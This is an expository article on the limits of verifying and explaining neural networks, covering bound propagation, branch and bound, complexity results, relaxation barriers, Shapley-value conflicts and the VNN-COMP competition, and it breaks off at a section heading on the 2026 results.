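# Limits of research on verifying and explaining neural networks, and the gaps that remain

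## What it means to verify or explain a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Researchers can inspect the arithmetic, but when a network has millions of weights, this rarely helps them predict its outputs or explain them.

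Verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves as required on every input in a given set, and explaining it means saying why it produced a particular output. Ordinary testing does neither, since it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Szegedy and colleagues showed how much testing can miss when they found that changes too small to see could alter the label that even very accurate networks gave an image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes that problem as still unresolved.

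### The verification problem

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the verification problem as whether h(x) > 0 for all x in C. C is the set of inputs under consideration. The function h runs the network on x and reduces the output to a single number, which is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. Together, C and h make up the specification, and a verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network meets it.

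A single number can represent several requirements. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, point out that requirements joined by "and" reduce to the smallest of their margins, and requirements joined by "or" to the largest. The verifier then only has to determine whether the minimum of h over C is positive.

The most common specification is local robustness, which requires that all inputs within a small distance of a given input receive the same label. For an image x0 and a distance ε, C contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x0 by at most ε, and h is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score. Other specifications depend on the network's task. In ACAS Xu, the oldest verification benchmark, the network advises an aircraft about a nearby intruder, and one of the nine original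 properties rules out the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network violates the specification, and a single one refutes the claim. A verifier can return one of three answers: proven, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. It returns unknown when it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

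A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proven is true. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines completeness slightly more strictly: a complete verifier must never return "unknown" and never report a violation where there is none. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to everything never proves a falsehood. It is harder to stay sound while answering often. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct "proven" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses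 150.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take the network g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 4·ReLU(x2 − x1), with both inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that g is at most 5, so h(x) = 5 − g(x). (For "at most" it is enough that h never falls below zero. The methods are the same either way.)

Bound propagation means computing, layer by layer, ranges that are guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. The simplest version uses plain intervals, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the two rules it needs. For a weighted sum, add up the smallest and the largest value each term can take, remembering that a negative weight swaps the two. For a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval. On g this goes as follows:

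- x2 − x1 lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.
- ReLU(x2 − x1) lies between 0 and 1, so four times it lies between 0 and 4.
- 3·x1 lies between 0 and 3.
- g lies between 0 and 7.

Since 7 is more than 5, the intervals do not prove the property. But g may never reach 7, so they do not refute it either, and the answer is "unknown".

In fact, g never exceeds 4. To reach 7, x1 would have to be 1 in the term 3·x1 and 0 in the ReLU term at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not track this kind of connection between values. In the textbook's starker example, a network that adds x to −x always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 when x is between 0 and 1. That range includes every possible output but is too wide to be of much use. A verifier that relies on intervals alone is therefore sound but incomplete.

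Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases until the computed bounds decide each one. The natural split for g is on the sign of x2 − x1, because the ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If x2 − x1 is negative or zero, the ReLU outputs 0 and g = 3·x1, which is at most 3. If x2 − x1 is positive, the ReLU outputs its input and g = 3·x1 + 4·(x2 − x1) = 4·x2 − x1, which is at most 4. These two cases cover every allowed input, so g is at most 4 and the property holds.

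The general algorithm that Bunel and colleagues describe does the same thing while keeping a list of cases, each with a lower bound on h. It drops a case as soon as that bound is above zero. For g, the list starts with one case, whose bound is 5 − 7 = −2. After the split, the bounds are 2 and 1, so both cases are dropped and the proof is finished. If the search had found an actual input that made h negative, it would have stopped with a counterexample. This happens with the stricter property "g is at most 3.5", which fails at the point (0, 1), where g is 4.

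A verifier can split the input set instead of the ReLU, but for g this takes three pieces rather than two. When x1 is between 0.5 and 1, the interval bound is 3 + 2 = 5, which is just low enough. When x1 is between 0 and 0.5, the bound is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, so the verifier must split this half again. The resulting quarters have bounds of 4.75 and 4.5, which are both low enough.

Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For inputs z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives g ≤ 3·x1 + 2·(x2 − x1 + 1) = x1 + 2·x2 + 2, which is at most 5. This proves the property without splitting because x1 is kept as a symbol, so the −2·x1 from the line cancels part of the 3·x1. The line is too loose to prove that g is at most 4.5, which is also true, so the verifier has to split for that property. α,β-CROWN, the program that won VNN-COMP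 in 2026, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is linear, and standard optimization methods find its exact minimum for that combination of signs. Branch and bound can therefore be complete, but it can also be slow because k ReLUs of undetermined sign allow up to 2^k combinations. Since the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

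### Three families of explanation

A proof that g is at most 5 does not explain why g(1, 1) is 3. Explanation methods offer several kinds of reasons, and their results conflict even on this one input.

**Feature attribution** gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought them into general use under the name SHAP. For a network with n features, the score of feature i is

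φ(i) = Σ over S of ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where S runs over all sets of features that do not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The difference at the end is what feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. So φ(i) is the average contribution of feature i over every order in which the features might arrive.

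The formula requires a value for features that are not yet known. Suppose we set them to 0. Then, for g at (1, 1), v(∅) = g(0, 0) = 0, v({x1}) = g(1, 0) = 3, v({x2}) = g(0, 1) = 4 and v({x1, x2}) = g(1, 1) = 3. Adding x1 first raises the output by 3, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its score is the average, 1. Adding x2 first raises the output by 4, and adding it second changes nothing, so its score is 2. The scores sum to 3, the amount by which the output exceeds g(0, 0).

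Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed treatment of missing features, only the Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the scores add up in this way. But missing features can be treated in several ways. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three versions. In the conditional version, v averages over values that fit the known features. In the interventional version, it averages as if someone had set the known features by hand, and in the baseline version, it plugs in a fixed reference point. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) has a slightly different list, with random draws in place of the fixed point. The choice matters a good deal even for g. Averaging each missing feature evenly over 0 to 1 changes the scores from 1 and 2 to about 0.17 and 0.67, while using (0, 1) as the reference point changes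 them to −1 and 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that this variety leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". They also showed that some versions credit features the model never uses. For example, if x2 is always a copy of x1 in the data, the two features carry the same information, so the conditional version splits the credit equally between them, even if the model does not use x2.

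A **minimal sufficient explanation**, also called an abductive explanation, gives a guarantee instead of scores. It is a set of input features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, and no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee over a stated set of inputs. Whenever an input from that set matches the original on the chosen features, the output must still have the required property. Checking this is a verification problem, and programs that search for such explanations use a verifier to solve it.

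At (1, 1), the explanation for g's output is x1 alone. With x1 held at 1, x2 − x1 is never positive, so the ReLU outputs 0 and g stays at 3 for every allowed x2. Holding x2 at 1 is not enough, since g is then 4 − x1 and ranges from 3 to 4. The guarantee holds only for the stated inputs. If x2 could go up to 2, g(1, 2) would be 7 and x1 would no longer suffice. There can also be more than one such explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example in which two features together form a minimal explanation, because neither is enough alone, while a third feature is enough by itself.

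With missing features set to 0, x2 has twice the Shapley value of x1, although it appears in no minimal sufficient explanation. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) presents such conflicts as conclusive evidence that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the concept "fundamentally flawed" as a tool for explanation. Both arguments assume that a feature should have no importance if it appears in no minimal sufficient explanation. That premise can be rejected, because raising x2 alone from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0 to 4, and someone who asks what moved the output away from the reference point has reason to count x2. The conflict establishes only that ranking features by Shapley value does not reveal which ones are needed to guarantee the prediction, which is still a problem for users of SHAP.

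**Mechanistic interpretability** explains a network by identifying the computations its internal parts carry out. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires such an explanation to concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One possible explanation of g is that the hidden neuron computes how much x2 exceeds x1, and the output adds four times this excess to 3·x1. A researcher can test this explanation by setting the neuron to zero. It predicts that the output will fall from 4 to 0 at (0, 1) and stay at 3 at (1, 1), and both predictions are correct.

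A rival account is that the network computes 3·x1 and 4·x2 − x1 and returns the larger. This gives the right output for every input because its formula is algebraically equivalent to the first account's. But it describes the mechanism wrongly, since g has no part that computes 4·x2 − x1 or compares it with anything. The two accounts differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. Faithfulness is easy to check in g but harder to check in a large network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and reached explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

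### Four complaints, and the evidence that could settle them

The oldest complaint is about **scale**. Bunel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that verifiers were far from coping with realistic networks. Boumazouza and colleagues still say in 2026 that exact methods quickly become intractable on such networks, and that the same computational burden limits explanations with guarantees. A theorem about worst-case complexity covers every possible algorithm, but the networks people train may not be the worst cases. Competitions measure real programs on particular networks. A success there proves that the task can be done, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. In VNN-COMP 2026, the time limits for a whole benchmark could total at most six hours, and the competing teams voted on which benchmarks entered the main track.

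Critics also object that verifiers prove **narrow properties**. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format for specifications, could describe only one network at a time and could not refer to hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, handles several networks and nonlinear operations. The format's grammar shows which properties researchers can specify, and a survey of benchmarks shows which ones they have chosen to verify. To judge whether a proven property protects anyone, one has to study the system that uses the network.

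Unreliable results are hard to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer to a competition problem beforehand. If one program reports "proven" and no other finds a counterexample, the claim stands. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every instance of one VNN-COMP benchmark as proven, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of the way it used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks with counterexamples hidden in them, so that they know the right answer in advance. Such a test can prove that a verifier is unsound, but a verifier that passes may still have other bugs. Researchers can similarly test explanation methods on models whose workings they already know, but the results may not carry over to other models.

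The last complaint is about **unrealistic settings**. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that specifications cover small regions around known examples, because nobody has a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use. Most verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed programs round, and researchers have found inputs where the rounding breaks a property that a verifier had proven. There is also a gap between the researchers who produce explanations and the doctors, pilots or engineers who are supposed to act on them. Experiments with people can measure whether an explanation improves decisions, but only for the participants and task studied. A case study of one real system, with all its complications, can show that a method worked or where it failed, but not how often either would happen elsewhere.

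## What theorems say about the cost of proofs and the limits of explanations

A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

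Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A user can quickly confirm a verifier's answer of "violated" by running the network on the counterexample. There may be no quick way to confirm an answer of "proven", because nobody knows a comparably short piece of evidence for it, and in general there probably isn't one.

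### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, and shows how to build a network that encodes it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each consisting of three true-or-false variables or their negations. Solving it means choosing values that make at least one item in every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

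(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Let an input of 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". The translation then works as follows:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise.
- "and" becomes a sum over the clauses.

The output counts the true clauses, so it equals 3 exactly when the formula is true. Setting X1 and X3 to true and the other two variables to false gives 3. If X3 is also false, the last clause fails and the output drops to 2. To prove that the output never reaches 3, a verifier would have to prove that no assignment of true and false values makes the formula true.

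The inputs are real numbers, and a list of linear inequalities cannot restrict them to 0 and 1, so even a contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. For example, if every input is 0.5, each item in each clause is worth 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, and every "or" outputs 1.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for some small ε, believing that only values of x near 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes. For example, both terms are zero at x = 2ε. Their replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

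Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess an input and check it, but they hadn't shown that the input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which side of zero each ReLU is on. Once those sides are fixed, the rest is a linear program (optimizing a linear function under linear constraints), which standard methods solve quickly. The original claim was therefore right, and the repair shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than from the inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved quickly.

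Hard networks can be very simple. Sälzer and Lange compress the construction into one hidden layer and one output:

N(x) = Σ over variables of |x − ½| − Σ over clauses of ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

Here |x − ½| takes two ReLUs, and a, b and c are the items of the clause, with 1 − x for a negated variable. Each variable contributes at most ½, and reaches ½ only when it is 0 or 1. The clauses can only subtract from this total, so with n variables the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The example above needs 11 ReLUs, and it has a solution if its output can reach 2.

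This question has the form of a local robustness problem in which the central input is 0.5 in every coordinate, the distance ε is 0.5, and the competing label has a constant score of 2. Verification therefore remains hard even when it is restricted to local robustness. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem also remains hard when each weight and bias must be zero, one particular positive number or one particular negative number.

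### Up to 2^k cases

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls a neuron unstable if bound propagation does not determine the sign of its input. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k cases. Each ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. They still proved several properties of these networks because their search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

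Many combinations of signs may also be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between off and on at a straight line in the plane. Ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 pieces, so ten neurons give at most 56 cases rather than 1,024. But this reduction depends on having few inputs. The networks in Sälzer and Lange's proof have one input per variable, and even a small colour image requires thousands of inputs.

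Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that even approximating the largest safe distance around an input to within a constant factor is NP-hard, according to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an informal online guide.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Verifiers can avoid splitting into cases by replacing each ReLU with something looser but easier to handle. The tightest convex replacement for a single ReLU is a triangle. If its input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the output y satisfies

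y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z between −1 and 1, the last condition is y ≤ (z + 1)/2, the line used to prove g ≤ 5 in the previous section.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of verifiers can never prove tighter bounds than these triangles allow. The family includes methods that minimize the relaxed problem directly and methods that solve its dual, a companion problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original. Salman and colleagues proved that the best attainable bound is the same for both, and they call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For g, the true maximum is 4, but no method in this family can prove a bound below 5, even with a faster solver.

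To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best triangle-based bounds exactly. This took more than 22 CPU-years, because every neuron needs its own linear programs. The table shows some of their results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. It gives bounds on the share of test images that the network mislabels or could mislabel after a change of at most ε per pixel. An exact solver with a one-hour limit gives a lower and an upper bound on this share, and the last two columns give upper bounds from relaxations.

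| Training method | ε | Exact solver, lower bound | Exact solver, upper bound | Best triangle relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On inputs altered by an attack | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified training | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the best relaxation overestimates the true share by at least 17 percentage points, since the exact solver proved that the share is at most 48.67%. In the second row, it overestimates by at least 27 points. Certified training, which adjusts a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, reduces the error to less than 3 points.

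Salman and colleagues also compared the largest distance they could prove safe with the smallest distance at which an attack succeeded. For MNIST networks without certified training, the proven distance was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller. The comparison used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may arise because the attack can miss nearby counterexamples.

They concede that a loose verifier may be good enough if training can produce networks on which it works well. Their example is interval bound propagation, the simple method that gave g ≤ 7. Its bounds are usually much looser than the triangle's, yet Gowal and colleagues had trained networks with it that reached the best verified accuracy at the time.

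### What intervals can never prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no training procedure can fully make up for the looseness of interval bounds. Their example has only three data points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so we can require a network to keep the right label at every distance below 1 from each point.

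One such network is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. For x between −0.9 and 0.9, its output never falls below 0.1. But interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if both could be 0.9 at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. It can prove the positive label only up to a distance of 0.5 from zero. If we write the same function as x + 1 − 2·ReLU(x), that distance falls to 1/3.

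Other networks may do better, but interval arithmetic fails on at least one interval for every network that meets the requirement. Any such network is continuous, so its output must be zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, there is an interval strictly between them whose computed range includes that output. Here the output is zero, so for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic cannot rule out a change of label.

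A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are evenly spaced, 2 apart, with alternating labels, and the proof only has to hold up to some distance α. If the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at the points themselves, no such proof is possible for 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). That threshold is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

Mirman and colleagues present these limits as an explanation of why, on the image dataset CIFAR-10, the best networks could be proven robust and correct on only about 60% of images, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The theorems probably don't explain this much. The three-point theorem requires proofs at every distance up to the point where differently labelled regions touch, whereas image benchmarks use one small, fixed distance. The stronger theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer.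 Mirman and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that suitably built networks can approximate any continuous function while remaining easy to analyse with intervals, though those proofs don't establish whether training finds such networks.

### Which barriers can be escaped, and at what price

Linear bounds are enough to avoid the three-point limit. For x between −r and r, ReLU(x) is at most (x + r)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (r − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms, so f(x) ≥ 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. Splitting the interval at zero also works, because one of the two ReLUs is then always zero on each side and the interval bounds become exact.

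*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle depends only on the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, but the new relaxation uses each input to that sum separately. In g, x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x2 − x1) can never exceed 1 − x1. Substituting this gives g ≤ 3·x1 + 4·(1 − x1) = 4 − x1, which is at most 4, the true maximum. The new relaxation takes more work because a neuron with many inputs can require exponentially many such inequalities. The algorithm therefore adds them only when needed.

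Multi-neuron constraints describe what several neurons can do together. Let a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangles allow a + b to reach 3, because they allow each neuron to be 1.5 at the point (1, 0). But a + b never exceeds 2, and adding this as a constraint removes the error. To find the tightest constraints for k neurons, however, a program may have to examine all 2^k combinations of their signs. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* accordingly states that the computation required grows exponentially with k. Keeping the groups small makes the method practical, but the method must then leave some true properties unproven, since a method that is both quick and complete would solve 3-SAT quickly.

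Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization that takes more computation, also captures interactions between neurons. The online guide ranks it as the tightest of the incomplete methods. But Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation is sometimes tighter, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

Branch and bound can overcome any of these relaxation limits, as it did when a single split proved that g is at most 4. But each further split can double the number of cases, so the number can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

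### The cost of the smallest explanation

A verifier can check whether a given set of features is a sufficient explanation. To find a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped, a program can start with all n features and try removing them one at a time, calling the verifier once per feature.

However, the result depends on the order in which features are removed. In the earlier example, features 1 and 2 are sufficient together and feature 3 is sufficient alone. A program that removes feature 3 first ends up with {1, 2} and cannot remove either of those. One that removes feature 1 first can then remove feature 2, and ends up with {3}.

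Finding the smallest explanation is harder than verification. The problem is to decide whether fixing some set of at most B features keeps the prediction the same for all values of the others. Checking one set is already as hard as verification, and finding the right set adds a search. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that for neural networks with true-or-false inputs, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. Even with a verifier that answered every query instantly, the number of queries could grow exponentially under standard assumptions, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*.

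A simpler model does not always make the shortest explanation easier to find. Barceló and colleagues found that this problem is easy for a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, but NP-complete for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. Checking any given explanation of a tree is quick, but searching for the shortest one takes time.

Refaeli and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to interactions between features. A neural additive model processes each feature with a separate small network and adds up the results. For such a model, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest explanation grows only linearly with the number of features. If each small network can take several features as input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if the number of features per network is capped at a constant. They recover efficient algorithms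 by limiting how the groups of features overlap or by requiring a stricter form of sufficiency.

These results all concern the smallest explanation. A user who accepts a larger one can use the n-call procedure, provided the verifier can handle the network.

### A sufficient feature with a score of zero

The conflict between Shapley values and sufficient explanations, on which Huang and Marques-Silva base their objection, becomes sharper if g's inputs can only be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Let the instance again be (1, 1). The outputs are

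g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 4, g(1, 0) = 3 and g(1, 1) = 3.

As before, {1} is the only minimal sufficient explanation, since feature 1 alone fixes the output at 3. For the Shapley values we need the average output when only some of the features are known:

- With nothing known, it is (0 + 4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.
- With x1 = 1 known, it is (3 + 3)/2 = 3.
- With x2 = 1 known, it is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.
- With both known, it is 3.

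Each score averages the feature's effect when it comes first and when it comes second:

φ(1) = ½ · [(3 − 2.5) + (3 − 3.5)] = ½ · [0.5 − 0.5] = 0

φ(2) = ½ · [(3.5 − 2.5) + (3 − 3)] = ½ · [1 + 0] = 0.5

The feature that guarantees the output gets a score of 0, and the only nonzero score goes to the feature that appears in no minimal sufficient explanation. The conditional and interventional versions give the same scores here because the inputs are independent.

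The reply is that Shapley values serve a different purpose. They measure how far the average output moves as features become known. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the average by 0.5 if nothing else is known, and lowers it by 0.5 if x2 = 1 is already known. These two effects cancel, so the Shapley value of x1 is zero.

One can apply the same formula to the other question by giving a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva would want. So the conflict comes from the values being averaged, not from the Shapley formula. Even so, users of SHAP cannot take a score of 0 to mean that a feature is irrelevant.

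### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions can also fail on other questions, such as what would happen if a feature changed slightly. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if, roughly, its scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that bend in different ways near the input, which holds for neural networks of moderate size.

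The functions p(x) = x and q(x) = 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) illustrate the idea with a single feature. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the baseline, any complete method must assign the whole difference to the only feature, so the feature's score at x = 1 is 1 for both functions. But at that point p has a slope of 1 and q has a slope of −2, so the score can't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. If the baseline is an average over many inputs, the same construction works with a few more bends in the function.

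Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to every possible way of reading the scores. In the worst case, any rule that uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the input does no better than flipping a coin. Its rate of correct answers when the truth is "yes" and its rate when the truth is "no" add up to at most 1. The result covers tasks that people use attributions for, such as telling a rejected loan applicant what to change, or detecting that a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

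The theorem does not rule out other methods. The slope of q at x = 1 shows directly how q responds to small changes, and the theorem does not apply to it because slopes are not complete. Here the slope is −2, while the difference from the baseline is 1. Running the model at x = 1.01 also works, since p gives 1.01 and q gives 0.98. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model on it.

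### More than one mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability may not avoid these problems, even though it looks inside the network rather than at its outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets its criteria. They trained small networks on simple logical functions, where an exhaustive search for explanations is feasible, and tried two strategies. One first finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that implements it.

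Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

In a toy example of this, two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x2 − x1), and the network answers "yes" when their sum is above zero. Deleting either neuron changes no answer, so each is a smallest part that reproduces the behaviour, and an explanation that names one is as good as an explanation that names the other. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the behaviour can also be interpreted in different ways, since "x2 is true and x1 is not" fits every case as well as "x2 is larger than x1".

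The less serious of these two ambiguities comes from too few tests, and trying the inputs 0.4 and 0.9 would favour the second interpretation. The other disappears only if the explanation includes both neurons, which means giving up the search for the smallest part. In a large network with a lot of redundancy, an explanation that includes everything may be too long to be useful.

Méloux and colleagues found examples of this problem, which refute the claim that the usual criteria always identify one mechanism, but they did not prove that every network has it. They also leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. An investigator who wants to know whether a network reached its answer for an acceptable reason needs more, especially if one explanation that meets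 the criteria gives an acceptable reason and another does not.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Sälzer and Lange note that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness. The architectures people use can therefore encode hard logic puzzles, but this doesn't mean that training produces such encodings. The networks in the proof are logical formulas written as weights, and they are hard to verify because the formulas are hard to solve.

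The theorems also don't give a size at which verification becomes impossible. A network with 20 unstable neurons has at most about a million cases, which a computer can work through. Similarly, if a model has 20 features and its smallest sufficient explanation has three, a program can find that explanation by checking every set of up to three features, which takes at most 1,351 calls to the verifier. The worst case for finding explanations arises only when both the models and the explanations become large.

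Functions like q show that attribution scores can suggest the opposite of a function's actual slope, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To measure that, researchers would have to compare trained networks' scores with what happens when the inputs change.

Trained networks can also be hard to verify. The networks in Salman and colleagues' table have only 200 hidden neurons, far fewer than most networks in use. After ordinary training, the exact solver ran out of time on many images despite having an hour for each problem. After certified training, it finished within the limit on networks of the same size, even though the NP-completeness theorem applies equally to both kinds of network.

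## How large a network can be verified, measured in competitions

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Salman and colleagues' experiments in 2019. In VNN-COMP 2026, the winning program solved 94% of the problems in the main track, including all those on a network with 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training). That figure depends heavily on who chose the problems and which ones they left out, so it doesn't show what share of the networks people use could be verified.

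### How the competition works

A competition problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 100 images to check on one classifier. The researchers who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, so they can spend the permitted six hours on a few long problems or many short ones. One benchmark of sentence classifiers, safeNLP, has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, while the benchmark for the image classifier VGG-16 has 18 instances that average 20 minutes. (The cap is not strict, since Ladner and colleagues list 15 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 for another.)

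The organizers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a graphics processor (GPU), and 10 of the 13 verifiers in 2026 used a GPU. The organizers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as safeNLP in the official score. But safeNLP contains almost a third of all instances, so it counts for much more in the overall share of instances solved.

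A benchmark enters the main (regular) track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and otherwise goes into an extended track. Teams have little reason to vote for a network that their own program cannot load. Researchers who entered a verifier in 2026 had also proposed or co-proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the team behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, accounted for seven of these. These researchers are well placed to find problems that challenge current methods, but such problems are not a representative sample of networks in use.

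Teams can also tune their verifiers for the competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose their settings before the organizers published the final test sets, so they could adapt to a type of network but not to the exact instances. The same verifier may perform worse on a new network.

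### The 2026 results

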